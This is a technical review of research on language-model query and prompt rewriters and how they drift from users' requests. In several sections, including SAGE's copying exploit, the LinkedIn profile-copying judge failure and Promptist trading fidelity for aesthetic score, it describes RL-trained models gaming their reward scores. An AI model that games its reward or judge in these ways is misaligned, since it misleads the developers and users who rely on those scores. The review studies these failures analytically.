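Kotte's second measure divides the frequency of a new word in the collection by the frequency of the word it replaced. A high value means the rewrite moved towards the collection's usual terms. For example, when "2019-nCOV" became "COVID-19", the score for that query rose from 0.32 to 0.87. The mean was 1,153 for the TREC-COVID queries that improved and 2.7 for those that got worse. The medians were 2.54 and 1.99, so a few extreme replacements produced most of the difference between the means. The measure explains some large gains well but explains little about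 how rewriting affected the typical query.

Rewriting can also hurt retrieval when the language model invents facts. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) first checked whether a language model could answer each query, then measured how much its expansions helped. With Llama-3-8B and BM25 on a large set of web queries, passages from Query2Doc raised nDCG@10 by 0.040 when the model knew the answer and lowered it by 0.011 when it didn't. Abe and colleagues attribute the losses to wrong names, which search engines weight heavily. GaQR, a model trained to paraphrase queries by imitating a larger model, made almost no difference when the answer was unknown, presumably because paraphrasing needs less knowledge. A passage with an invented name can stay on topic, so this failure only partly overlaps with drift.

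Ambiguous queries show drift more directly. For queries with at least four meanings, Abe and colleagues ranked the meanings by the popularity of the matching Wikipedia pages and scored the results separately for each one. Expansion generally helped or did no harm for the most popular meaning but did worse for the rarer ones, so someone who wanted a rare meaning would get results about something else.

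This narrowing can also raise a score. On web topics with four or more subtopics, adding keywords raised BM25's nDCG@10 by 0.113 but lowered recall in the top 100 by 0.174. Some of the drop in recall may be an artefact, because Abe and colleagues dropped documents that no assessor had judged, and the expanded queries may have retrieved more of those.

So untrained models already lean towards popular meanings, and a trained rewriter may inherit this from its starting model. The closest figure to a direct count of drift in an untrained rewriter is Ren and colleagues' 4.16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That figure excludes unsupported additions.

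### Several reformulations at once

V and colleagues varied the number of reformulations that GenQR produced, from 3 to 50, on the 43 questions from 2019. A few extra reformulations improved recall in the top 100, but adding more steadily lowered it. With 50, recall was worse than with the original query alone.

They attribute the decline to drift, which is plausible, but they inferred this from the lost recall and didn't measure the fidelity of the reformulations. GenQR joins its output to the original query, so with 50 reformulations the user's words make up only a small part of the text. Recall could fall for that reason even if every reformulation were faithful. Optimization pressure didn't cause the decline, because GenQR doesn't select reformulations by score.

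Their remedy, ReformIR, searches with each reformulation separately and pools the results. It then estimates each document's relevance with a weighted sum:

$$s(d) = \vec{w} \cdot \vec{x}_d$$

The list $\vec{x}_d$ contains the document's BM25 score for each reformulation and for the original query, plus a score from RM3. MonoT5, a slower and more accurate ranker, scores the most promising documents against the original query. ReformIR adjusts the weights $\vec{w}$ to match MonoT5's scores, picks the next batch of documents and repeats until it reaches its scoring limit. It lowers the weight of a reformulation that keeps retrieving irrelevant documents. For a question about the ingredients of an injection called Supartz, it gave little weight to a reformulation about the ingredients' purpose.

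With five reformulations and a budget of 50 documents, the share of relevant documents found was as follows.

| Test set | Original query | GenQR | GenQR with ReformIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.389 | 0.401 | 0.453 |
| 2020 | 0.478 | 0.525 | 0.594 |
| 2021 | 0.242 | 0.224 | 0.299 |
| 2022 | 0.115 | 0.136 | 0.170 |

ReformIR's larger pool of documents doesn't explain the gain, because V and colleagues merged a similar pool with a standard rule that treats all reformulations equally, and the results were close to plain GenQR's. But ReformIR chooses among documents as well as reformulations, and it adds RM3, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from suppressing drift.

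### Relevance feedback from a language model

ADORE improves its query expansion by judging the retrieved documents against the original query. GPT-4.1 writes five passages, and BM25 searches with those passages and the original query. The model then uses a second prompt to grade the top ten documents from 0 to 3 against the original query. In the next round, it reuses distinctive terms from high-graded documents and avoids terms from low-graded ones. The loop runs for up to five rounds.

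On the 2020 Deep Learning questions, nDCG@10 rose from 0.480 with the original query to 0.648 after the first round, which has no feedback, and 0.706 after the second. Later rounds added little. Across the three Deep Learning sets, ADORE improved 71% of queries and harmed 20%, even though it checks every round against the user's words. That is still a better balance than RM3 achieved on older collections. Extra rounds sometimes lowered the score, as on earth science questions, where it fell from 0.521 after one round to 0.490 after five.

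It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from preventing drift. Bigdeli and colleagues didn't test a version that graded documents against the expanded query, which would have isolated the effect of the anchor. Their example suggests that the improvement came from better vocabulary instead. For a question about the tissue in bronchioles, the first passage was already on topic and scored 0.610. The final passage, with more precise anatomical terms from the collection, scored 0.916. When the model received only the low-graded documents, as examples of what to avoid, the scores on the 2019 and 2020 questions were slightly lower than with no feedback.

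The loop is also expensive. On biology questions, it made 40 model calls and cost about 10 cents per query, while Query2Doc made one call and cost about a tenth of a cent.

Otero and Parapar, in *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, use a language model only to filter documents, so it writes no query text. Llama 3.1 8B accepts or rejects each top-ranked document, and RM3 then expands the query with terms from the accepted ones. In one version, the prompt also included TREC's notes on what counted as relevant for each topic. They measured average precision on 50 test topics from each of two collections.

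| Method | Robust04 (news) | WT10G (web pages) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.183 | 0.152 |
| RM3 | 0.200 | 0.159 |
| RM3, filter given the short query | 0.214 | 0.172 |
| RM3, filter also given TREC's notes | 0.239 | 0.212 |
| RM3, only documents known to be relevant | 0.275 | 0.283 |

Otero and Parapar report that the notes also sharply reduced the number of damaged queries, though they give no figures. The notes went only to the filter, and RM3 still started from the short query, so the improvement came from giving the filter a fuller description of what the user wanted. Real users rarely supply such a description, and a judge that receives only "electric heater parrot" has no evidence that the owner is worried about fumes rather than burns.

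## Experiments with rewriters trained on retrieval scores

Rewriters trained on retrieval scores often produce odd queries, full of repeated words and stock phrases. There is little direct evidence that they lose the user's topic, partly because few researchers have measured fidelity. Most of these rewriters learn from label-based scores, which should discourage drift, and some have learned to return the original request unchanged.

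### Early trained rewriters

Nogueira and Cho (2017), in *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to build a new query from words in the original query and in the Wikipedia articles that a first search returned. Rocchio's formula and RM3 use the same kind of material, but this model learned which words to pick. Its reward was recall in the top 40 results. Nogueira and Cho trained a separate version for each of three tasks.

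| Task | Recall, original query | With relevance-model feedback | With trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the paragraphs under a Wikipedia heading | 43.6% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Find the article that answers a clue from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 23.4% | 30.5% | 33.7% |
| Find the papers that a given paper cites | 12.9% | 12.3% | 15.1% |

The rewriter could drop any of the user's words and faced no direct penalty for adding useless ones. One version sometimes picked words like "the". The version with the best recall wrote queries averaging 47 words, while one that chose words in sequence and could stop early had almost as high a recall with an average of 15.

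Nogueira and Cho ran the query "Northwestern Connecticut Community College" through a rewriter trained on each task. The one trained on Wikipedia headings selected words such as "serves" and "accreditation". The *Jeopardy!* rewriter selected proper names that could be answers to a clue, including "Tunxis" and "Quinebaug". The citation rewriter selected "hospital", "library", "arts center" and "cancer center", because a paper's references cover varied subjects. This fits the prediction that rewrites drift towards whatever raises the score, though it is a single example and the training queries differed as well as the labels. Whether "cancer center" counts as drift depends on the user, because it may help someone find varied references but would mislead someone who wanted to know about the college.

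*Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017) also used *Jeopardy!* clues. The rewriter sent its text to BiDAF, a model that picks an answer from search-result snippets. The reward was F1, a measure of word overlap between BiDAF's answer and the correct one. The snippets came with the original clue and stayed the same whatever the rewriter wrote, so a bad rewrite could make BiDAF pick the wrong answer but couldn't bring in off-topic documents.

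The rewriter started as a paraphrasing model. Its best single rewrite scored 31.0 before reinforcement learning and 36.8 afterwards, against 34.6 for the original clue. The full system sent 20 rewrites and used another model, which also received the original clue, to choose among the answers. It scored 45.6 with reinforcement learning and 42.9 without it, so most of the gain over the original clue came from trying many rewrites and choosing among the answers.

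Buck and colleagues also tested the rewriter's paraphrasing on image captions. BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written references, fell from 11.4 before reinforcement learning to 8.6 after. This resembles the pattern that signals drift, in which the score rises while fidelity falls. However, BLEU also penalizes clumsy wording, and image captions are very different from quiz clues.

The follow-up paper, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018), suggests that clumsiness was a large part of it. After training, 99.8% of rewrites began with "What is name", perhaps because nearly all the answers were names. The rewriter also repeated important words and added variants of them.

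| Version | Gandhi clue | Mountain clue | Opera clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue as the rewriter received it | gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace | tertiary period, india plowed eurasia highest mountain range formed | melody heard opera serse, better known us x rated persian king |
| Rewrite before reinforcement learning | Who influenced count wrote war? | What is eurasia highest mountain range? | Melody heard opera serse thing? |
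| Rewrite after reinforcement learning | What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace? | What is name were tertiary period in india plowed eurasia? | What is name melody heard opera serse is better persian king? |

Training made the English worse but often restored content that the paraphrasing model had lost, such as "gandhi" and "persian king". In all nine examples Buck and colleagues print, the trained rewriter kept at least as many of the clue's words as the untrained one, and in most it kept more. A few chosen examples can't establish a trend, and counting shared words can mislead. For example, the trained rewrite of the mountain clue keeps five of the clue's words but leaves out the mountain range the clue asks for. Still, the examples fit the prediction that fidelity can hold steady or improve when the score relies on accurate labels.

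Training sometimes went wrong in two ways. The rewriter could produce the same meaningless question for every clue and still earn a fair reward, because BiDAF could often pick out a likely answer from the snippets alone. Buck and colleagues usually prevented this with an extra reward for varied word choices. The rewriter could also end up barely changing the clue, which was safe because BiDAF had been trained on the original clues.

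*Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models that answer questions with the help of search. The rewriter writes the search queries, a search engine finds documents, and the answering model reads the documents together with the original question. According to *MaFeRw* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the reward combined the accuracy of the answers with their "hit" rate. A drifted query can mislead the answering model only through the documents, so drift does less harm, but training also penalizes it less.

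### A training loop without human labels

Cha and colleagues, whose label-based score is described above, needed no human labels for training. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads a company document and writes a situation in which someone would need it, with a question to match. The situation and question form the query, and the document is its label.
2. The rewriter, a model with 4 billion parameters, samples eight rewrites of the query.
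3. The retriever searches with each rewrite, and a program computes the nDCG of the labelled document in the top three results. It subtracts a penalty for text outside the required format.
4. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, using the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

5. The update makes rewrites with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

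Suppose one of eight rewrites retrieves the document in first place, another retrieves it in second, and the other six don't retrieve it. The rewards are 1, 0.63 and six zeros, so the advantages are about 2.2, 1.2 and −0.6. No step compares the wording of a rewrite with the query.

Cha and colleagues trained a separate rewriter for each of four retrievers. The table gives nDCG@3, multiplied by 100.

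| Retriever | Original query | Rewriter before training | Rewriter after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page images | 73.8 | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| Keywords | 72.9 | 20.0 | 79.7 |
| Dense | 74.1 | 25.6 | 71.0 |
| Keywords and dense combined | 81.9 | 27.0 | 81.2 |

Training improved the rewriter for all four retrievers, but only two of the trained rewriters beat the original queries. A developer who compared them only with the rewriter before training would have counted all four as successes. The trained rewriters were also highly specialized. The one trained for the dense retriever scored 10.3 with the keyword retriever.

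The trained rewrites were more than twice as long as the queries. For page images, the average rose from 191 to 504 characters. Cha and colleagues print two rewrites by this model, translated from Korean, and both repeat that something "must be expanded". One query asked how to cover a home camera for privacy while using an app to watch a pet. The rewrite still mentions the camera, the app and the pet, but most of it is about the need to expand the camera-cover function, and it breaks off mid-sentence. A search engine may handle the repetition, but a chatbot that received only this text might take it as a request for a new feature.

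In *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train rewriters on nDCG@10 with four retrievers. Average scores over 11 sets of questions rose from 45.0 to 56.9 for BM25 and from 61.5 to 64.1 for the strongest retriever, Qwen3-Embedding. The rewriters learned a different style for each retriever. They tended to write lists of keywords for BM25 and text that resembled a passage for Contriever, a dense retriever trained on Wikipedia passages.

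Small changes in a rewrite's form could greatly change its retrieval score. For a question about whether a person can be white and Latino, the rewrite "Can someone be both white and Latino" scored 0.542 with Contriever, while "Being white and Latino" scored 0.965. Both have the same topic, so much of what a rewriter learns from such scores may be about style.

Yuan and colleagues then tested the Contriever rewriter on BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests it hadn't been trained on. The average score rose from 28.8 to 35.0, but scores fell on three of the 14 test sets. The largest drop, from 83.4 to 77.3, was on Quora, where the task is to find another question with the same meaning. Rewrites that read like passages probably look less like the target question. This fits the prediction that losses occur on requests that need different treatment from the majority. But each score is an average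 over a whole test set, so the results don't show how many individual queries got worse.

### Copying as an exploit

*SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from *MaFeRw*, reproduced earlier rewriting methods and found pervasive reward hacking. The rewriters had learned to copy the original query, which is the opposite of drift because a copy preserves the query exactly.

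Copying was rewarded because the retriever already handled the original queries well. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the original queries had an average nDCG@10 of 0.663. Rewrites by the untrained model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 0.637, so a copy would often have had a positive advantage under GRPO. Wang and colleagues add that many retrievers have been trained on these benchmarks, which makes them sensitive to harmless changes in wording.

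The labels were also tied to the original request, so switching to an easier question did not help. A copy of the request would not have had this advantage over an easier question under a score that ignored the original request.

Wang and colleagues reproduced DeepRetrieval, which trains a language model directly on retrieval scores. On HotpotQA, their version scored 0.668 and the original queries scored 0.663. On NFCorpus, a set of medical queries, both scored 0.368. Frequent copying of the original queries would produce results like these, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often this model copied.

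"Reward hacking" is a debatable name for this. The score for a copied query accurately reflects the results users get, which are the same as they would have had without a rewriter. Copying is the right decision for requests that rewriting would damage, and older selective expansion methods tried to identify those requests. The problem was that the rewriter stopped exploring rewrites that might have improved results for the other requests. Wang and colleagues also describe this as a local optimum, which seems more accurate.

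They tackled it in two ways. They changed the prompt to encourage new wording, and they subtracted a fixed penalty $p$ from the reward for an exact copy:

$$r_{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{base}} - p & \text{if the rewrite is identical to the original} \\ r_{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The paper describes a penalty of 0.05 but reports the following test on HotpotQA with 0.02.

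| Training condition | nDCG@10 | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows the query to stay unchanged | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt that encourages new wording | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Same prompt, plus the penalty | 0.692 | 99.8% |

Most of the effect came from the prompt. The penalty eliminated nearly all the remaining copies but didn't improve retrieval. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have forced changes to queries that were already optimal.

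The penalty could push rewrites away from the request. With $p = 0.05$, a changed query earns more than a copy if its retrieval score is less than 0.05 lower, so training can reward making a good query slightly worse. But the penalty applies only to exact copies, and the rewriter can avoid it by adding a harmless word. The share of queries changed doesn't distinguish such a tiny edit from a completely different question. The nearly unchanged retrieval score suggests that serious drift was uncommon.

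The prompt may be a greater risk. One of its examples expands "COVID policy 2021" into "COVID-19 government travel and quarantine policies in the year 2021". Someone interested in school closures or vaccination would get a narrower search than they asked for. A rewriter that follows this example will add constraints that the user didn't ask for.

### Job-search queries at LinkedIn

In *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn LinkedIn members' profiles into short job-search queries. An LLM judge compares each query with the profile and grades it from 1 to 5, and a program rescales the grade to between −1 and 1. The evidence about query rewriting is indirect, because the input is a profile instead of a request and the score doesn't involve a search.

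A good query had to be "portable", meaning it kept the member's role and perhaps their seniority and field, but left out details such as employers, towns and dates. Liu and colleagues first trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on examples, then on the judge's grades with a small KL penalty. They tried GRPO and three other reinforcement learning methods.

Liu and colleagues evaluated the results with the training judge, Qwen3-8B, and with an independent judge, Llama-3.3-70B. The independent judge graded 1,000 profiles using stricter criteria that also penalized overgeneralizing and needless refusals to suggest a query. The researchers treat differences of up to 0.03 on the independent judge's scale as ties.

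| Training | Independent judge | Training judge | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.595 | 0.282 | 14.1 |
| GRPO | 0.559 | 0.374 | 17.1 |
| GRPO with a rule against copying | 0.706 | 0.548 | 17.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.702 | 0.524 | 16.7 |
| RLOO | 0.688 | 0.525 | 17.2 |
| PPO | 0.612 | 0.389 | 18.3 |
| GRPO with a weaker rubric | −0.646 | −0.815 | 105.9 |

The last row shows the clearest failure. The weaker rubric, an earlier set of grading criteria, didn't penalize copying from the profile. The model learned to produce queries that averaged 106 characters, and both judges rated them poorly under the newer criteria. A judge can easily overrate copied text because everything in it is true of the member. Comparing the output with the input therefore didn't prevent this failure until the criteria penalized copying.

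Plain GRPO with the newer rubric comes closest to the pattern expected from reward hacking. The training judge's score rose by 0.092, while the independent judge's score fell by 0.036. But that drop is barely larger than the margin for a tie, and the table gives only one result for each method.

The rule against copying gave the lowest possible reward to any query that contained six consecutive words or a date range from the profile. GRPO scored 0.147 higher with the rule than without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the rule stopped GRPO from earning undeserved high grades by copying text. REINFORCE++ and RLOO did about as well without the rule, and neither copied from profiles.

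GRPO may be more vulnerable because it reacts as strongly to a small mistake by the judge as to a large one. If three sampled queries get a reward of −0.5 and a copied one gets 0, RLOO gives the copied query an advantage of 0.5, because it compares each reward with the average of the others. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives an advantage of 1.73. If the rewards were −1 for the three queries and 1 for the copy, RLOO's advantage would be 2, but GRPO's would still be 1.73.

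However, the queries from plain GRPO averaged only 17.1 characters, almost the same as with the rule. Six consecutive words are usually much longer, so long copied passages must have been rare by the end of training. Liu and colleagues don't report how often plain GRPO copied or how often the rule applied. The rule may have helped early in training, or part of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

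The training judge's scores also exaggerated the improvement. With the rule, GRPO gained 0.265 over the starting model on the training judge's scale and 0.111 on the independent judge's, a ratio of 2.4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the judges differ in criteria and model family, so the ratio doesn't isolate bias in the training judge. The starting model was also much closer to the maximum on the independent judge's scale, which left less room to improve. GRPO with the rule closed 37% of the remaining gap on the training judge's scale and 27% on the independent judge's, a smaller difference than the ratio of 2.4 suggests.

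### How few studies measured fidelity

Cha and colleagues, the *SAGE* team, and Yuan and colleagues do not report how often training changed a request's topic or constraints. Neither do two other recent studies, one on conversational search and one on legal and medical search. Liu and colleagues did at least have an independent judge compare the output with its source before and after training.

Yuan and colleagues do report a measure called semantic drift, but it compares rewriters with one another. They turned the successful queries for each retriever into vectors that represent meaning, and measured the distance between the averages for two retrievers:

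$$\text{RE-MMD}^2 = \lVert \mu_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

Multiplied by 100, the distance in meaning was typically below 2, while a similar measure of difference in wording often exceeded 20. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the rewriters sought the same information in different styles. But if the rewriters for BM25 and Contriever both dropped the parrot from the heater question, their queries would still be close in meaning. The measure also leaves out unsuccessful queries, where harmful drift is most likely.

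*MaFeRw* trained a conversational rewriter using human rewrites of follow-up questions as a reference for what the user meant. Wang and colleagues used a reward that combined word overlap with the human rewrite, similarity to the correct document, the ranking of results and the quality of the final answer. They also used a KL penalty.

Wang and colleagues used two sets of conversations, QReCC and TopiOCQA. Training on overlap with the human rewrites alone raised the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result) from 0.488 to 0.490 on QReCC and from 0.302 to 0.372 on TopiOCQA. The gain on TopiOCQA was larger than with any of the other three terms alone. An anchor of this kind therefore needn't make retrieval worse. The combined reward did best on both sets, with 0.503 and 0.380, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it without the human rewrites,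 so it isn't clear how much the anchor contributed.

They also tracked rewriters on QReCC between 1,000 and 2,500 training steps. When the reward depended only on documents, retrieval gradually improved, but the answers got slightly worse or fluctuated. This is modest evidence that further optimization can raise a retrieval score without helping the user, though it doesn't show that drift was the cause.

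An example in *MaFeRw* shows how a retrieval score can miss a false constraint. A conversation about the Tour de France began with the 1985 race and moved on to Henri Cornet, the youngest winner. The user then asked "Which year?" A rewriter trained only on human rewrites and another trained with the method of Ma and colleagues both produced queries asking in which year Cornet had won the 1985 race. The *MaFeRw* rewriter left out 1985. All three queries had a reciprocal rank of 0.5, so the retrieval score didn't distinguish them. But given either faulty query, the answering model replied that Cornet had not won in 1985, instead of giving the correct year, 1904.

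*Think Then Rewrite* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied legal and medical questions that shared few words with the documents that answered them. The original legal questions found the right law in the top ten results only 27% of the time, so a rewriter that copied them would have earned little reward. Training rewarded the rewriter for finding the labelled document, for how much better that document scored than irrelevant ones, and for using the right output format. The rewriter raised the success rate on legal questions to 49%. Gains on the medical questions were smaller, from 43% to 46%, and the paper's version of DeepRetrieval did worse on them than the original questions, at 39%.

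Li and colleagues present two rewrites as successes, but both seem to serve the user less well. In one, a person married for nine years had received a fake marriage certificate and asked about legal liabilities. The rewritten question was about "forging and selling state organ documents". It retrieved the labelled law on forged documents but dropped the marriage and added selling, which the user hadn't mentioned. In the other, someone asked why a low fever had lasted a month, and the rewrite included a suggestion to look into tuberculosis and typhoid. Both diseases appear in the labelled document, so the guess improved the search. For a patient whose fever had another cause, the same guess could lead the search away from the answer.

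## Experiments with rewriters trained on scores of generated images and text

The most direct measurements of drift in trained rewriters come from image generation. In an audit on difficult prompts, two rewriters trained on image scores removed or contradicted an object the user had named, one in 16% of cases and the other in 38%. The audit didn't include the model both rewriters started from, so it can't show how much of the drift came from training on the score. In a newer experiment, training on a score tied to the user's prompt made the images match that prompt better.

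### Promptist

Hao and colleagues trained Promptist, the first well-known rewriter of image prompts, in two stages. They started with GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million parameters, and 90,000 prompts from Lexica, a website that collects image prompts. They made four simpler versions of each prompt by cutting or rephrasing it, then trained the model to restore the original. For example, it learned to add "concept art, dramatic, fantasy, pixiv" to "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail".

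The second stage was reinforcement learning. For an original prompt $x$ and a rewrite $y$, the score was

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[a(i_y) - a(i_x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\min(20\,c(x,i_y) - 5.6,\ 0)\bigr] - \eta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $i_x$ and $i_y$ are images generated from the original prompt and the rewrite, $a$ is a predicted aesthetic rating, and $c$ is the CLIP similarity between an image and the original prompt. The last term, with $\eta = 0.2$, is a KL penalty that keeps the rewriter $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model from the supervised stage.

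Similarity above 0.28 adds nothing to the score, so the scores of a rewrite whose images reach 0.29 and one whose images reach 0.35 can differ only through the aesthetic rating and the KL penalty. On DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, images from the unchanged prompts already averaged 0.28. When the unchanged prompt's images reached at least that level, the score gave Promptist no incentive to match the request more closely.

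| Prompts | Aesthetic rating | Similarity to original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Users' plain descriptions | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| The same with style terms added by people | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| Rewriter after supervised training | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Rewriter after reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 0.26 |

The drop in similarity from 0.28 to 0.26 lowers the total by about 0.4 points, while the aesthetic rating rose by 0.79. The total should then rise by about 0.39, close to the 0.36 that Hao and colleagues report. Promptist raised its score by giving up some similarity for a higher aesthetic rating, which the formula allows.

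Reinforcement learning did not cause this loss. Similarity had already fallen to 0.25 when the model learned to imitate Lexica prompts, and it rose to 0.26 after reinforcement learning. Even this small recovery is doubtful, because reinforcement learning raised the total score by 0.07 and the aesthetic rating by 0.11. If both figures come from the same images, the similarity part of the score fell slightly. The discrepancy could be due to rounding or to the cap, since raising an image's similarity further above 0.28 increases the average similarity but not the score.

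Lower similarity also doesn't necessarily mean drift. The style terms that people added to their own prompts lowered it by the same amount, and those people presumably knew what they wanted. Hao and colleagues judged that images with a similarity of about 0.26 were relevant enough.

They did see one clear sign that the score could reward the wrong image. Very long rewrites occasionally produced attractive but misleading images, especially when the user's input was short, like an image label, so they varied the maximum rewrite length at random between 15 and 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) during training. They don't say how often misleading images appeared before or after this change.

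Promptist also tends to turn plain requests into artwork. It rewrote "The roof is wet from the rain" by adding "digital painting", "concept art" and "illustration". These additions break no stated constraint, but they introduce a new one that would probably disappoint a user who wanted a photograph. Hao and colleagues attribute the preference for artwork to the Lexica prompts, most of which name an artist, and not to the aesthetic score.

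Three people compared images from the original and rewritten prompts and generally preferred those from the rewritten prompts. The published results show which images they found more pleasing, but not whether the images still matched the request.

### Stock endings

Yun and colleagues tested how much of Promptist's score came from endings it added to many different prompts. They collected its most frequent endings and attached them to new prompts by a simple rule. They also trained their own rewriter, PAG, from the same supervised model, using the same aesthetic and similarity scores. PAG learns to sample rewrites from the KL-penalized optimum described earlier, with $\beta = 0.05$, instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring ones. Each score below is for the best of 16 rewrites, averaged over prompts.

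| Original prompts | Supervised model | Promptist | Fixed endings | PAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexica | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| DiffusionDB | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| COCO image captions | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Short sentences by ChatGPT | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The fixed endings beat Promptist on captions and short sentences, and came close on the other two sets. A rule that doesn't depend on the request can therefore produce much of this score. This fits the prediction that a stock phrase will spread if it raises the score on most requests. It is also fairly reassuring about topic drift, because an ending leaves the user's words in place and mostly changes the style.

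Reinforcement learning also made the rewrites of a given prompt more alike. On Lexica prompts, the average distance between them fell from 0.13 for the supervised model to 0.09 for Promptist, where 0 means identical in meaning. The distance for PAG was 0.32. Image diversity differed much less between methods, at 0.19 for Promptist and 0.21 for PAG on captions.

High diversity is not evidence of fidelity, because rewrites that depart from the user's request in different ways are also diverse. Some of PAG's variety comes from adding adjectives and descriptions as well as endings, which creates more chances to change what the user asked for.

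### An audit of five kinds of drift

*Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) compared Promptist and PAG with methods that search for a better prompt each time a request arrives. The November 2026 version includes an audit of drift. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read the original prompt and the final rewrite without seeing the images or the method's name. It checked whether the rewrite had changed any style, object, attribute, count or relation between objects that the user had specified.

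The audit used two sets of 64 prompts. The simple set contained short sentences such as "A bird sits on a branch." For the hard set, Kim and colleagues started with 185 prompts that had several objects, exact numbers or fine details, and kept the 64 whose images scored worst on DSG, a measure of how well an image matches a text. DSG turns the original prompt into yes/no questions, and a vision model answers them from the image.

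In the search methods, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote up to 160 candidates per prompt under an instruction to keep the meaning, and the method returned the one with the highest score. Promptist and PAG produced 16 candidates, and the best one went to the judge. These are the results on the hard prompts:

| Method | Style | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Relations | DSG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | – | – | – | – | – | 0.475 |
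| Promptist | 7.8% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 0.552 |
| PAG | 15.6% | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 0.508 |
| Seven search methods | 0% | 0–1.6% | 0–1.6% | 0–1.6% | 0–3.1% | 0.590–0.650 |

One prompt describes a raccoon in formal clothes with a top hat, a cane and a garbage bag, painted in the style of Van Gogh. Promptist's rewrite keeps the clothes, hat, cane and the reference to Van Gogh, adds "Trending on artstation", and leaves out the garbage bag. This is the same kind of error as dropping the parrot from the heater question.

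On the simple prompts, the search methods showed no drift. Promptist changed only relations, in 4.7% of cases, and PAG's highest drift rate was 6.3%, for attributes. A test on simple prompts alone would have missed most of the drift.

Both trained rewriters raised the average DSG score on the hard prompts, even though they often dropped part of the request. The search experiments on query expansion would lead us to expect a higher average with worse results on a minority of prompts. Here, the generator may already have been failing to draw the missing objects, since it handled these prompts worst, so leaving an object out of the text would lower the score little. Choosing the best of 16 rewrites by DSG also raised the average. That choice should favour faithful rewrites, so a typical rewrite by Promptist or PAG may drift more often than the audit suggests.

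### What the audit can't separate

The contrast between trained rewriters and search methods is large, but the two groups differ in too many ways to attribute it to training on a score. Promptist and PAG run on GPT-2, a 2019 model that may copy long descriptions inaccurately. GPT-5.6 Luna is far more capable and had an explicit instruction to preserve the meaning. The hard prompts also looked unlike most of the captions, labels and shared prompts that the older rewriters were trained on.

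Auditing the supervised model on the same 64 prompts would have helped narrow down the cause. If that model also dropped the garbage bag, the likely cause would be imitation or limited ability, but if it kept the bag, reinforcement learning would be the main candidate.

The comparison between Promptist and PAG is more informative, because they share the starting model, most of the training data and the main parts of the score. Model size therefore can't explain why PAG altered objects in 24 of the 64 prompts and Promptist in 10. PAG also had higher training scores in every comparison by Yun and colleagues, which fits the prediction that more optimization pressure leads to more drift. But PAG also aims for variety, and that could cause drift by itself. Researchers would need to audit several checkpoints from the same training run to separate the two explanations.

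The near-zero figures for the search methods may also understate drift. Finding no drift in 64 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The judge also counted drift only when a rewrite violated something the user had stated. It was instructed to allow compatible additions and ignore "possible unspecified intent". The best-performing search method, RATTPO, turned "A car drives on a road" into a cream-coloured classic car on a sunlit Mediterranean road, with olive trees, lavender fields and distant villages. The judge found no drift in this or any other RATTPO rewrite, although this one would not match the intent of a user who had imagined a motorway at night.

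The judge's instructions were also inconsistent about omissions. They count removing an object as object drift, but the final rule limits reports of drift to rewrites that contradict or change a constraint, and excludes those that merely leave something open. A judge that followed the final rule strictly could excuse a missing garbage bag, so the true rates may be higher. Kim and colleagues say their own inspection supported the finding of drift in Promptist's rewrites, but they don't report how often they agreed with the judge.

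Strong optimization doesn't always cause drift in stated constraints. The search methods tried ten times as many candidates as the trained rewriters and almost never broke a constraint. Both scores in the audit compared the image with the original prompt, so this result fits the prediction that an anchor reduces drift. The instruction to keep the meaning may have mattered just as much, but the audit had no condition without it to test this.

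### Changing the scorer

Kim and colleagues changed the score in RATTPO and kept the rest of the procedure the same, so it is also a good test of whether rewrites move towards whatever the scorer rates highly. In each round, the language model compares the 16 best and 16 worst prompts so far and writes four guesses about what would raise the score. It then writes two new prompts for each guess. The model never receives a description of the score.

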